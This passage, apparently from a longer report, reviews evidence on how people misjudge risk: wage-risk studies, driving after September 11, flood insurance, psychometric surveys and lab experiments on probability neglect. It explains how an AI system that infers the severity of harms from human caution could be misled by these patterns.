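The numerator is the severity of the injury, and the denominator is what an extra dollar is worth to the worker on average. The ratio expresses severity in dollars, much as the one-step model of care expressed it in seconds of delay.

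The extra pay workers require to accept a risk depends on how much they value money as well as on how severe the injury would be. Someone with little money usually gains more from an extra dollar, and so requires less pay to risk an equally bad injury. Viscusi notes that richer workers require more pay to accept the same risk. A system trained mostly on the choices of poor workers could therefore underestimate how severe injuries are, unless its designer corrected for income.

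#### From theory to an estimate

Jobs differ in many ways besides danger. Well-paid jobs tend to be safer, because people with more money choose safer work and firms have more reason to protect employees they have spent a lot to train. A simple comparison of wages and death rates can therefore make danger appear to lower pay.

Economists usually solve this by comparing workers who are otherwise similar. They fit an equation that predicts each worker's wage from education, experience and other features of the person and the job, along with the risk of death, the risk of lesser injury and the compensation paid for injuries. The coefficient on the risk of death gives the value of a statistical life. Viscusi reports that attempts before the 1970s mostly failed because researchers lacked detailed data on individual workers. Industry averages mix cautious and bold workers, and safe and dangerous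 firms, so estimates based on them can't be tied to anyone's preferences.

The US Department of Transportation values a statistical life at $14.2 million in analyses with a base year of 2025. At that value, a worker would want about $1,420 a year to accept an extra 1 in 10,000 risk of death. The department's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2013* set the 2012 figure at $9.1 million, based on the best evidence then available. The increase since then comes from adjustments for prices and real incomes, not from observations of workers becoming more cautious.

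Government safety rules can imply very different values for a life. Viscusi cites estimates from the 1980s that fire protection in aircraft cabins cost $200,000 per life saved, while a workplace asbestos standard cost $89.3 million. An observer can infer little from the cabin rule, since it is consistent with any value above $200,000. The asbestos rule, read as a deliberate trade, implies that a life is worth at least $89.3 million, over six times the current official figure even before adjusting for inflation. Dread of cancer might explain some of the difference. So might laws that require regulators to give cost little weight, and a learner could easily mistake the effect of those laws for a belief that asbestos deaths are exceptionally bad.

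#### What workers know about their risks

Wage studies also depend on what workers believe. Viscusi says the ideal measure would be the risk as the worker and the firm see it. Some surveys asked workers whether they thought their job exposed them to hazards, but researchers have usually matched each worker to the official death rate for their industry or occupation. Researchers who use the industry rate can end up assigning a clerk in a mining company's office the same death rate as a miner.

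Suppose the workers in the example above thought the extra risk was 1 in 5,000, twice the true figure. They accepted $1,000 for that risk, so they value a statistical life at $5 million. An economist who uses the official death rate still gets $10 million. The distortion factor is 2, the same as the workers' error about the odds, as in the one-step model. If the workers thought the risk was 1 in 20,000, the economist's estimate would be half the value they actually place on a statistical life.

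The people in dangerous jobs are also unusual, because workers who mind danger least will take the riskiest jobs for the smallest bonuses. Viscusi points out that a more cautious worker would need a larger bonus to join them. For the same reason, a robot could learn little from experienced steeplejacks about how much an office worker would mind a fall, even if the steeplejacks judged the odds perfectly.

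Wage estimates still rest on much better evidence than Starr's curves, because they use thousands of individual choices and control for many other influences on pay. They work best for ordinary risks that workers have had time to learn about. The next two cases involve rare disasters, which people have much less experience with.

### Driving instead of flying after September 11

After terrorists hijacked four airliners in the United States on September 11, 2001, and killed about 3,000 people, many Americans avoided flying. *Out of the Frying Pan into the Fire* (Gigerenzer, 2006) reports that airline passengers flew 20 per cent less distance that October than a year earlier, 17 per cent less in November and 12 per cent less in December. Gigerenzer proposed that some people drove instead of flying, and that some of them died on the roads as a result. He calls the attack a "dread risk", meaning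 a rare event that kills many people at once.

Nobody recorded how many people drove instead of flying, so Gigerenzer looked for signs of the switch in traffic figures. If people were replacing flights with car trips, driving should have grown most on rural interstate highways, which carry much of the country's long-distance traffic.

| Period | Change in miles driven from a year earlier, all roads | Change on rural interstates |
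|---|---|---|
| January to August 2001 | +0.9% | +1.0% |
| October to December 2001 | +2.8% | +5.2% |
| January to March 2002 | +3.1% | +3.7% |
| April to September 2002 | +2.9% | +2.2% |
| October 2002 to March 2003 | +0.5% | −0.2% |

The pattern fits his explanation well for the first six months. It fits less well after that, because driving on rural interstates grew more slowly than driving in general.

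Gigerenzer then counted fatal crashes. His baseline was the average for the same months in 1996 to 2000, plus nine crashes a month because crashes in 2001 had been slightly above average before the attacks. From October 2001 to September 2002 there were 1,505 more fatal crashes than this baseline. At 1.06 deaths per crash, that comes to 1,595 deaths, about six times the 256 deaths he counts on the four planes. He stresses that the number is an estimate, since a study of this kind can't rule out every other explanation.

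#### Challenges to the estimate

The extra driving may explain only part of the increase in fatal crashes. Driving grew about 2 percentage points faster than usual, while fatal crashes were roughly 4 per cent above the baseline. Unless the extra miles were unusually dangerous, something else probably contributed too.

Su, Tran and colleagues (2009), in *Driving under the influence (of stress)*, suggest that stress caused extra road deaths after the September 11 attacks. They re-examined the last three months of 2001, for which Gigerenzer's *Dread Risk, September 11, and Fatal Traffic Accidents* (2004) had estimated 353 extra deaths, and found no significant national increase in miles driven or deaths. In the Northeast, however, deaths rose significantly, as did fatal accidents in which police issued a citation for alcohol or drugs. On this account, people near the attacks drove worse, whether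 or not they had given up flying.

The national result is weak evidence against Gigerenzer. The test for miles driven used only nine monthly figures, so it would miss an increase as large as the one in the data about three times out of four. Other researchers have found increases in driving after the attacks, especially in states with a lot of highway per resident.

Estimates of the extra road deaths after the September 11 attacks vary widely with the baseline. Using the trend from earlier in 2001 as the baseline gives 1,018 extra deaths over three months, almost three times Gigerenzer's first figure for the same period. But most of those deaths happened on local roads, and a disproportionate share were pedestrians and cyclists, which is hard to explain by people driving long distances instead of flying. Another estimate attributes as many as 2,300 road deaths to the attacks over a longer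 period. Deonandan and Backwell (2011, *Driving deaths and injuries post-9/11*) looked at only the first 20 days and found that the death rate barely changed, although less severe injuries increased.

#### What a learner would infer

Nobody disputes that people avoided flying. A learner needs that fact and a measure of how dangerous the alternative was, but not the number of people who died on the roads.

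American Scientist's *Flying and Driving after the September 11 Attacks* (2003) put a passenger's chance of dying on a nonstop flight at about 79 in a billion, based on flights by ten major US airlines from 1992 to 2001, including the four hijacked ones. Driving the average length of such a flight, 1,157 kilometres, carried a risk of death of about 5,090 in a billion even on rural interstates, the safest roads, making it about 65 times as risky as flying. Flying would have been as dangerous as driving only if attacks on the scale of September 11 had happened about once a month for ten years.

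If a traveller makes that journey by car out of fear, a learner that assumes the traveller knows the odds has to conclude that dying in a plane is more than 65 times as bad as dying in a car. The inferred ratio is even higher because driving also takes longer. Suppose the drive takes eight extra hours, worth $20 each, and the tickets and petrol cost the same. With a death on the road valued at $14.2 million, the risk of the drive is equivalent to losing about $72, and the extra time to losing $160. Avoiding the flight must therefore be worth at least $232 to the traveller, which implies that a death in the air is as bad as losing almost $3 billion, more than 200 times the value for a death on the road.

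Hardly anyone would defend that ratio. In the severity formula, the distortion could be in the perceived probability of a crash, in the extra weight, w, that dread gives to the loss, or, as is probably true for many travellers, in both. A learner can't tell which from the choice to drive. It might also have the cost of care wrong. New security checks made flying slower and more annoying, so some people may have driven to avoid them. A recession was also under way, so part of the drop in air travel would have happened without any fear.

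How people act on fear also depends on the alternatives available to them. In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed about 200 people. Gigerenzer reports that Spaniards took fewer trains for about two months, but that road traffic and fatal crashes also fell. He suggests that Spain had less of a car culture and better public transport, and that decades of terrorism had made an attack less shocking. A learner that observed only road traffic would detect caution about terrorism in the American records but not in the Spanish ones, though people in both countries had avoided the kind of transport that was attacked.

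### Insurance after disasters

Flood insurance costs money and protects against a loss, so a learner could try to infer the size of the loss from a household's decision to buy it. Insurance is not care in the strict sense, because it does not prevent floods. A household that weighs the odds should buy a policy that covers its whole loss if the premium is less than p·w·L, where p is the perceived probability of a flood, w is the weight the household gives the loss, and L is the loss.

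Justin Gallagher examined flood insurance purchases across the United States in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014). The number of policies in a community jumped in the year after a flood, then fell steadily back to its earlier level. The number also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with a flooded one.

Suppose a flood would cost a household $100,000 and the true chance of one is 1 in 100 a year. After a flood nearby, the family thinks the chance is 1 in 50 and would pay up to $2,000 a year for insurance. After several dry years, it thinks the chance is 1 in 500 and would pay only $200. If the premium is $800, the family buys the policy and later lets it lapse. A learning system that was given both maximum prices and assumed the family knew the true odds would infer a loss of $200,000 in the first case and $20,000 in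 the second, although neither the true odds nor the actual loss changed.

Perceived probability most likely explains this pattern. Gallagher found that it best fits a model in which people learn from floods but then forget them, or never had full information about past floods. Vivid memories of ruined furniture could also temporarily raise w.

Some of the initial rise may be reasonable, because flood maps can be out of date and a flood is evidence that the danger is greater than people thought. The decline is harder to defend. If the true chance of a flood is 1 in 100 each year, a decade will pass without one about 90 per cent of the time, so a dry decade is very weak evidence that the river has become safer.

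Legal requirements also account for some new flood insurance policies. Property owners in the United States who accept certain kinds of federal aid after a flood have to buy this insurance and keep it. A learner that ignored the requirement would overestimate how worried those owners were.

Unlike most records of caution, insurance records can follow the same household for years. If its possessions, income, premium and legal obligations stay the same while the most it would pay for cover falls to a tenth of what it was, p·w must have fallen by the same factor. At least one of the learner's two severity estimates is therefore wrong, but independent flood data is needed to find out which.

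## What surveys find about why some hazards frighten people more than others

Insurance records can show that a family's sense of danger has changed, but not what the family believed or felt. Researchers can ask about both in a survey, and can compare dozens of hazards at once. In the main approach, which psychologists call the psychometric paradigm, people rate many hazards numerically and researchers look for patterns that explain why some seem worse than others. Fischhoff and colleagues ran the first such survey in response to Starr's work and published it in 1978. Their participants were Oregon members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, and their spouses.

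Surveys record what people say about hazards, not how carefully they act around them. Survey results can suggest which risks a system that learns from people's caution will overestimate or underestimate, but they are weaker evidence of how large the errors will be.

### How the surveys work

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 survey online in 2013 with 75 people from across the United States. They kept the original list of 30 activities and technologies, which runs from bicycles and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. The survey had three parts:

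1. **Risk or benefit.** One group of 33 people judged the risk of dying from each activity, counting everyone it affects. The other 42 judged its benefits to society. Each person gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an activity that seemed twice as risky as the lowest got 20.
2. **Acceptability.** Everyone said whether each activity was too risky, acceptable as it was, or safe enough that it could be riskier. People who chose "too risky" then said how many times safer it would have to be.
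3. **Characteristics.** Everyone rated each activity from 1 to 7 on nine scales: how voluntary the risk is, how soon the harm comes, how well the people exposed understand it, how well science understands it, how far skill can control it, how new it is, whether it kills many people at once, how much people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

Only the last of the nine scales comes close to measuring severity. "Perceived risk" in these surveys is a judgement about deaths across society, influenced by whatever else people associate with the word "risk".

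People's rankings of the 30 activities changed little in 35 years. The rankings by perceived risk had a correlation of 0.83 with those from 1978, and the rankings by benefit had a correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean an identical order. Handguns, nuclear power and smoking were near the top for risk in both surveys, and food colouring and vaccinations were near the bottom.

Rankings differ much more between groups of people. Slovic and colleagues report that League members and students both ranked nuclear power as the riskiest of the 30, while members of a business club ranked it 8th and experts ranked it 20th. Experts ranked X-rays 7th, and League members ranked them 22nd. Experts' judgements of risk closely follow the number of deaths a year. Laypeople can estimate those deaths fairly well when asked, but their judgements of "risk" also depend on factors like the potential for catastrophe.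 A high risk rating therefore doesn't prove that someone has the odds wrong.

### Dread and unknown risk

Ratings on many of the nine characteristics are correlated. In the 2013 data, the hazards people dreaded most also tended to seem fatal, catastrophic and hard to control, and new hazards tended to seem poorly understood. Factor analysis is a statistical method that summarises these overlapping ratings in fewer than nine scores. It first finds the weighted sum of the nine ratings that accounts for as much of the variation between hazards as possible, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for as much of the remaining variation as possible.

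Two sums, which researchers call unknown risk and dread risk, captured 84 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. In a 1987 paper, Slovic associated unknown risk with hazards that are new, delayed, unobservable and poorly understood, and dread risk with those that are uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and unfairly distributed. Slovic and colleagues report similar dimensions in surveys with other groups and longer lists of hazards, sometimes with a third for how many people are exposed.

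Nuclear power and X-rays both expose people to radiation, but in 2013 Fox-Glassman and Weber's participants rated nuclear power 5.3 out of 7 for dread and X-rays 2.5. For catastrophic potential, the scores were 6.0 and 2.0. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) suggest that people associate nuclear power with nuclear weapons, and add that people often underestimate the risks of X-rays. An AI system that learned about radiation from people's caution could judge the same dose to be much more harmful if it came from nuclear power than from an X-ray.

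The make-up of the two dimensions has also changed. In 1978 the likelihood of death dominated the dread dimension, and controllability belonged mostly to the other dimension. By 2013 lack of control was one of the main components of dread, and the dread dimension accounted for 37 per cent of the variation between hazards, up from 21 per cent. A designer who based a correction for dread on the older survey would be correcting for a somewhat different form of dread than the newer survey found.

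Dread raised perceived risk in 2013, as expected, but unknown risk lowered it by about the same amount. The likely reason is that the unfamiliar hazards on the list, such as food colouring and contraceptives, also seemed unlikely to kill anyone, while people know that handguns and smoking do. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine characteristics as separate predictors, newer hazards seemed riskier than older ones that were otherwise alike. More controllable hazards also seemed riskier, which is hard to reconcile with the role of control in dread. The estimated effect of any single characteristic is uncertain, however, because the nine characteristics overlap and the list had only 30 hazards.

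### When fear and demanded safety come apart

An AI system that learns from people's cautious behaviour relies on fear and caution going together. In 1978 they seemed to, since the riskier people judged an activity to be, the more they wanted its risk reduced. The correlation was 0.66 among those who had judged risk first and 0.75 among those who had judged benefit first. In 2013, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, and neither was statistically significant.

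| Activity | Perceived risk | Times safer it should be (people who first judged risk) | Times safer it should be (people who first judged benefit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handguns | 77 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Nuclear power | 64 | 2.5 | 2.7 |
| Smoking | 56 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| Police work | 54 | 12.4 | 14.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| Skiing | 29 | 12.1 | 7.1 |

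Handguns had the highest perceived risk of all 30 items, yet on average people wanted almost no reduction in that risk. People rated motor vehicles considerably less risky, but those who had judged risk wanted them to be about eight times safer. A system would therefore rank handguns as a worse hazard than motor vehicles if it learned from perceived risk, but as a much lesser one if it learned from demands for safety.

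The wording of the question explains part of this. Fox-Glassman and Weber told participants that a risk is acceptable when more safety would not be worth the cost of restricting or changing the activity. Answers therefore depend on both the danger and the cost of care (k in the one-step model). Someone can believe that handguns kill many people and still oppose restrictions, because they value owning a gun or doubt that restrictions would work. The same person may think that carmakers could make cars much safer at little cost.

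This can't be the whole explanation, since the 1978 survey used much the same wording. Fox-Glassman and Weber point out that people had become more accepting in general. They judged 66 per cent of risks acceptable and 26 per cent too high, compared with 40 and 50 per cent in 1978. Many of the activities had become safer since then, and the League members were probably more alike, and perhaps more demanding, than a sample from the whole country. Fox-Glassman and Weber also suggest that people now think science understands nearly all of these hazards, which may have weakened the link between risk and the wish for more safety.

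The survey's format may also have contributed, because choosing "acceptable" took one click, while the other answers led to a question that needed a number. The whole survey took about 90 minutes and paid $3, so tired participants had a reason to choose "acceptable". Large answers can also shift the average a lot in such a small group. If one of the 33 people who judged risk had demanded that skiing become a million times safer, that answer alone would have raised the group's average by half. But both groups gave high figures for police work, skiing and motor vehicles, so one extreme answer can't explain them. Leaving those three out also weakens the correlation in the risk group to about 0.1.

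With only 30 hazards, a correlation of 0.19 could easily come from a true value as high as 0.5, so fear and demanded safety may still be related, but they are clearly not interchangeable. Older data suggest that the link depends on what the learner compares. Slovic and colleagues compared different people's opinions of the same hazard. For 28 of the 30 hazards, people who thought the hazard riskier than others did also tended to want it made safer, and the correlation averaged 0.43 across all 30. If that still holds, a learner can reasonably guess that the more careful of two workers beside the same robot arm is more frightened. If workers take more care around robot arms than around forklifts, the learner has less reason to conclude that the arms are worse, but it needs this kind of comparison to trade one hazard off against another.

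### Accidents as warnings

People may also want more precautions after an accident because they have learned something from it. Slovic and colleagues asked 21 women to rate ten imaginary accidents. In one, a reactor partly melted down and killed one person. In another, a bus skidded on ice and killed 27. The number of deaths closely predicted how much suffering the women thought an accident caused, but had no relation to how much effort and money they thought should go into preventing another one. They wanted more to go into prevention when the accident revealed a danger nobody had known about.

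This is often sensible. A bus crash caused by ice on one road is weak evidence about the safety of other buses, whereas faulty steering in a new car model could kill the driver of any car of that model. But an AI system that treats preventive effort as a measure of severity would make mistakes even if everyone involved judged the odds well. If a company spent heavily on prevention after a minor but puzzling accident, the system would infer that the accident was terrible, when the company had raised its estimate of the chance of another one.

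In a second study, 78 students rated how far an accident killing one or two people would serve as a warning of worse to come. Their ratings correlated 0.71 with a hazard's score on unknown risk and 0.58 with its score on dread. People may therefore show little concern about an unfamiliar hazard until it causes an accident, and then show a great deal. A learner's estimate would depend on whether it recorded people's behaviour before or after the first accident.

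### Judged frequency of causes of death

Perceived risk combines several judgements, so it helps to look separately at how likely people think each hazard is to kill. In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978) asked students and members of the League of Women Voters how often people in the United States die from each of 41 causes. They told one group that motor vehicle accidents kill about 50,000 people a year, and another that electrocution kills about 1,000. The second group gave lower estimates for most causes, in some cases by a factor of five. The absolute estimates therefore mean little, but the comparisons between causes are informative.

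People overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They also gave some causes much higher estimates than others of similar frequency. In the group that started from motor vehicle accidents, the typical estimate for homicide was about 8,400 deaths a year, against a true figure of nearly 19,000. The estimate for diabetes was about 2,100, against nearly 39,000, which made it proportionally about eight times further off. If people took precautions in line with these beliefs, a learner given the true frequencies would overstate the severity of homicide relative to diabetes by a factor of eight.

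That number is only a rough guide, because a national death count doesn't show each person's own chance of dying. Someone with diabetes in the family may be careful about sugar whatever they think of the national figures.

Newspaper coverage seemed to explain the pattern. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic and colleagues describe a count of the deaths reported by two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States. Diseases killed almost 100 times as many people as homicides, but the papers ran about three times as many articles about homicides. The number of reported deaths correlated about 0.70 with people's estimates of how common each cause of death was. After allowing for the actual frequency of each cause, the correlations rose to 0.89 and 0.85 for the two papers. Slovic and colleagues note that editors may instead be printing what readers already find important.

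In *The perception of dramatic risks*, Pachur (2024) argues that the media are biased but people's minds are not. He points out that the 1978 study never tested statistically whether people overestimate dramatic causes of death. According to TUM (2024), his university, he found that deaths among people's own acquaintances affect their judgements more than media coverage does.

The dispute matters to anyone collecting demonstrations because errors that newspapers spread to everybody would not average out. Errors that come from the deaths people know about personally differ between demonstrators, so some should cancel out in a large and varied group. Pachur's challenge is specific to dramatic causes of death. It does not rule out the more general tendency to overestimate rare causes, which would distort a learner's estimates in the same direction as probability neglect.

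Asking people to be more objective does not seem to work. Lichtenstein and colleagues told participants about the sources of bias and asked them to avoid it, but the participants could not. People's confidence is not a good guide to their accuracy either. In a follow-up that Slovic and colleagues describe, participants said which of two causes of death was more common and gave odds that they were right. When they gave odds of 100 to 1, they were right only 73 per cent of the time. A system that gave the most weight to its most confident demonstrators would still learn many of their errors.

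### How fear changes perceived benefits

People's fear of a hazard may distort their view of its usefulness as well as its danger. In both 1978 and 2013, the average risk and benefit scores of the 30 activities were unrelated, but one group of people had rated the risks and another the benefits. More recent studies had the same people rate both.

In *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025) asked 382 people to rate 24 activities and technologies, nine of them related to newer concerns such as global warming and fake news. People who saw more risk strongly tended to see less benefit. In *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link*, Frank (2022) found the same pattern among about 350 people, with correlations between perceived risk and benefit of −0.62 for Covid-19 vaccines and −0.46 for handguns.

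Reviewers assessed the plan for Frank's study before any data were collected, and Chambers (2022) records their comments in *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*. One reviewer warned that a comparison across so few hazards would reliably detect only a very strong correlation, however many people took part. Another reviewer, Fox-Glassman, wrote for Peer Community in Registered Reports that she did not know whether the correlation credited to the 1978 study was real or an artefact. Across hazards, Frank estimated a correlation of −0.69 among people who rated both risks and benefits, but this estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of −0.87 to −0.33. The results for single hazards are based on hundreds of people and are much more precise.

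Correlations like these come at least partly from how people think and feel about a hazard. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, by Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues, describes an experiment in which people judged a hazard's benefits as lower when it was made to seem riskier, and its risks as lower when it was made to seem more beneficial. Some of the correlation could also arise because people who find something useful learn that it is safe.

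When fear makes people underestimate a benefit, it creates a separate source of error for a learner. Suppose a new machine would save a worker $100 of effort, but the worker is afraid of it and sees only $40 of benefit. The worker refuses to use it because the expected harm seems to be worth at least $40. A learner that knows the true benefit will conclude that the expected harm is worth at least $100, so its lower limit on severity will be two and a half times too high. If the worker also overestimates the odds of an accident, the two errors multiply.

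### Averages and individuals

Most of the psychometric results describe averages. Researchers average the ratings for each hazard over all participants and then analyse the 30 averages, which makes people look more consistent than they are. If each person's ratings of dread and of risk both followed one shared pattern across hazards, plus independent noise with four times the variance of the pattern, one person's two sets of ratings would correlate at 0.2. The averages over 50 people would correlate at 0.93, because averaging cancels most of the noise.

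Slovic and colleagues used the answers of 95 laypeople to check how far the theory held for individuals. Across hazards, average perceived risk correlated 0.68 with average dread and 0.71 with the likelihood of death. When they compared people's answers about one hazard at a time, the correlations averaged only 0.19 and 0.26. People who dreaded a hazard more than others did were only slightly more likely to think it riskier.

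They reply that comparisons between people make the theory look weaker than it is. Careless answers have more influence when they aren't averaged, and some people avoid extreme numbers while others favour them. If everybody dreads nuclear power, differences in dread can't predict who thinks it risky, even if dread is what makes everybody think so. One study they cite tried to avoid this last problem by recruiting 367 people likely to disagree about nuclear power, including environmentalists, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers. It found many of the same relationships as the studies that used averages.

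The reply is reasonable, but it only shows that the theory *could* hold for individuals. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found both dimensions in averaged ratings but only modest support for them in individual ones. A designer with recordings from hundreds of people might therefore use a hazard's dread score as a warning that their shared caution could be excessive, but the score is little help in judging from one worker's recordings whether that worker is too careful.

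Researchers also influence the results by choosing the scales. Respondents express concern about threats to future generations when asked to rate hazards on that scale, but Slovic and colleagues cite a survey with open questions in which nobody mentioned such threats. The characteristics that predict questionnaire ratings may therefore differ from those a worker thinks about when a robot arm swings past.

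### The likely direction of error

Dread is the best-supported source of inflated severity. People rate dreaded hazards as riskier in nearly all of this work, and in the older surveys they also wanted those hazards reduced more and regulated more strictly. The evidence on voluntariness is much weaker than Starr's factor of 1,000 suggests. The correlation between voluntariness and perceived risk was close to zero in the older data, though Fox-Glassman and Weber found that involuntary hazards seemed riskier once they controlled for the other characteristics.

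For familiar and controllable hazards, the more useful evidence is how people see themselves. Slovic and colleagues report that most people consider themselves better than average drivers and less likely than average to be harmed by the products they use. Poor drivers make trip after trip without an accident, which seems to confirm their skill. At the time, a fatal accident happened about once in 3.5 million trips. Suppose a seat belt halves the chance of death, and a driver would pay 2 cents to avoid the nuisance of putting it on. A learner that assumes drivers know the odds will infer that anyone who leaves it off values their own life at less than $140,000, about a hundredth of the current official value of a life.

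The table gives the most likely direction of error for each characteristic. Even where surveys support a link between a characteristic and perceived risk, its effect on how carefully people act is an inference.

| The hazard seems | Likely error in inferred severity | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Dreaded | Too high | Surveys consistently link dread with perceived risk; the effect on care is inference |
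| New | Too high, especially after a first accident | Mostly inference; survey results on newness conflict |
| Involuntary | Possibly too high | Inference; the link with perceived risk appears in some analyses only |
| Familiar | Too low | Inference from uneventful experience; smoking and handguns are familiar and still seem very risky |
| Controllable | Too low where people overrate their own skill | Inference; in 2013, controllable hazards seemed riskier after allowing for other characteristics |

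## What laboratory experiments show about fear and the use of probabilities

An experimenter can hold a harm fixed and change only its odds, whereas the hazards in a survey differ in both their odds and their kind of harm. One group might be told that an electric shock has a 1 per cent chance of happening and another that it has a 99 per cent chance. Each group would then say what they would pay to avoid it. If people respond in proportion to the odds, the second group should offer about 99 times as much.

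Rottenstreich and Hsee (2001) argued in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* that people's choices depend much less on the odds when an outcome stirs strong feelings. Psychologists call such outcomes affect-rich, and outcomes like losing a small sum of money affect-poor. On this account, people react strongly when an affect-rich outcome goes from impossible to possible or from likely to certain, but hardly notice changes in between.

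### Shocks, kisses and a failed replication

Sunstein's *Probability Neglect* (2002) describes an experiment in which some people imagined facing a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock" and others a $20 penalty. The table shows the median amount each group would pay to avoid its outcome, and the severity a learner would infer if it knew the odds and divided the payment by the probability.

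| Outcome | Payment to avoid a 1% chance | Payment to avoid a 99% chance | Severity inferred from the 1% group | Severity inferred from the 99% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 penalty | $1 | $18 | $100 | $18 |
| Electric shock | $7 | $10 | $700 | $10 |

The learner would conclude that a shock is about 69 times as bad when its probability is 1% as when it is 99%. It would make the same mistake about the penalty, but by a factor of only 5.5. *Overreaction to Fearsome Risks* (Zeckhauser and Sunstein, 2009) adds that people would pay a median of $19.86 to avoid a certain shock. The payment therefore almost doubled between a 99% chance and certainty, after rising by only $3 between 1% and 99%.

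If people pay the same to remove two risks, the learner's error is as large as the ratio of the probabilities. Suppose a worker would pay $100 to remove either of two hazards, one with a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a wrist and the other with a 1 in 10,000 chance. The learner infers that a wrist broken by the first hazard is as bad as losing $100,000, and one broken by the second is as bad as losing $1 million. A robot with these values would accept nine extra wrists broken by the first hazard to prevent one broken by the second.

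The only direct replication of Rottenstreich and Hsee's work seems to have tested a different experiment from the same paper. In that experiment, 40 people chose between a kiss from their favourite film star and $50. The share choosing the kiss was 35 per cent when both prizes were certain and 70 per cent when each had only a 1 per cent chance, as if the low probability reduced the appeal of the money but not of the kiss.

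In *Many Labs 2*, which repeated 28 psychology experiments with large international samples, Klein and colleagues (2018) gave the same choice to 7,218 people. The kiss was chosen by 51 per cent of people when it was certain and 47 per cent when it was unlikely. The odds ratio was 0.87, where 1 would mean no difference, so the effect was small and in the opposite direction to the one the original theory predicts. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists no other attempt to repeat the experiment.

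This failure is a reason to trust the shock result less, because both results came from the same paper. The case for probability neglect would be weak if it rested on that paper alone. The failure does not count directly against the claim about fear, since a kiss is a pleasant prize.

### Choosing between side effects

Better evidence comes from experiments that compare the same person's choices about unpleasant outcomes and about money. Pachur, Hertwig and Wolkewitz (2014), in *The Affect Gap in Risky Choice*, first asked 40 students in Basel how much they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of equally effective drugs, each with some chance of a side effect. They also chose between pairs of gambles with the same probabilities, in which a monetary loss equal to the amount the student would pay to avoid each side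 effect took its place.

One student might pay 20 Swiss francs to avoid fever and 25 to avoid insomnia. Drug A has a 15 per cent chance of causing fever, and drug B a 10 per cent chance of causing insomnia. The expected losses are 3 francs for A and 2.50 for B, so someone who weighs outcomes by their probabilities picks B. Someone who follows the minimax rule instead picks the option whose worst possible outcome is milder. That is A, because fever is milder than insomnia, and it would still be A if the chance of fever were 90 per cent.

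The students reversed their choice between the money and side-effect versions of a problem 46 per cent of the time. Of the reversals where expected value and minimax favoured different options, 86 per cent matched expected value for money and minimax for side effects. Careless slips should have gone in both directions equally often.

Pachur and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 96 students, this time hiding the outcomes and probabilities behind boxes on a screen. Expected value best described 73 per cent of the students when they chose between monetary losses, and minimax best described 76 per cent when they chose between side effects.

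The students did look at the odds, but they seem to have given them little weight. In each side-effect problem, they opened outcome boxes 4.5 times on average and probability boxes 4.0 times. Even the people whose choices looked like minimax opened probability boxes more than four times per problem, though minimax does not use probabilities.

#### Testing minimax against prospect theory

Pachur and colleagues compared minimax mainly with expected value, which uses probabilities as they are. In prospect theory, the leading account of how people choose between gambles, a person instead multiplies how bad an outcome feels by a decision weight, which usually exaggerates small probabilities and plays down large ones. Someone with very distorted weights could make many of the same choices as someone who follows minimax.

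Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, separated the two by giving 82 students 44 matched pairs of problems, enough to analyse each student individually. The students chose the same option in both versions only 54.7 per cent of the time, barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. This probably overstates how inconsistent people are in everyday life, because in 40 of the 44 pairs the milder side effect was also the more likely one, a combination the researchers used so that the theories' predictions would differ.

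The next table shows, for each kind of rule, the share of students whose choices it fitted best. "Weighs the odds" refers to expected value in the study by Pachur and colleagues and to prospect theory in the study by Suter and colleagues.

| Students | Choice | Weighs the odds | Minimax | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pachur and colleagues, 40 | Money | 60% | 5% | 35% |
| | Side effects | 30% | 45% | 25% |
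| Pachur and colleagues, 96 | Money | 73% | 21% | 6% |
| | Side effects | 20% | 76% | 4% |
| Suter and colleagues, 42 | Money | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| | Side effects | 29% | 31% | 40% |
| Suter and colleagues, 40, who saw their own prices beside the side effects | Money | 92.5% | 2.5% | 5% |
| | Side effects | 32.5% | 22.5% | 45% |

All four groups used the odds less when side effects were at stake than when money was. Showing people the prices they had put on the side effects made little difference, so the effect is not simply due to money having a number attached. But minimax did much worse in the later experiment, where neither theory described the largest group of students better than guessing did.

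The scoring may partly explain why some students were unclassified. Suter and colleagues penalized each theory for its flexibility, and prospect theory has four adjustable numbers per person while minimax has one. After that penalty, prospect theory's average fit on side effects was only slightly better than guessing, so some of the unclassified students may have weighed the probabilities inconsistently.

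The prices could also have biased the test towards minimax. Expected value depends on how much worse insomnia is than fever, while minimax depends only on which is worse, and people can probably report that more reliably. Pachur and colleagues got very similar results when they replaced the prices with ratings of how upset each side effect would make people. This is somewhat reassuring, though ratings can be imprecise too.

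#### How flat the weights are

For a learner, it matters less than one might expect whether minimax or prospect theory is right. Suter and colleagues used this formula for the decision weight of a probability p:

w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

A lower γ makes the weight respond less to changes in the odds, and a higher δ raises all the weights. Among students who saw no prices, the average γ fell from 0.49 for money to 0.34 for side effects, and the average δ rose from 1.72 to 5.58. With these averages, raising the chance of a monetary loss from 1 to 10 per cent multiplies its weight by about 2.4, from 0.15 to 0.37. The same change for a side effect multiplies its weight by about 1.3, from 0.54 to 0.73.

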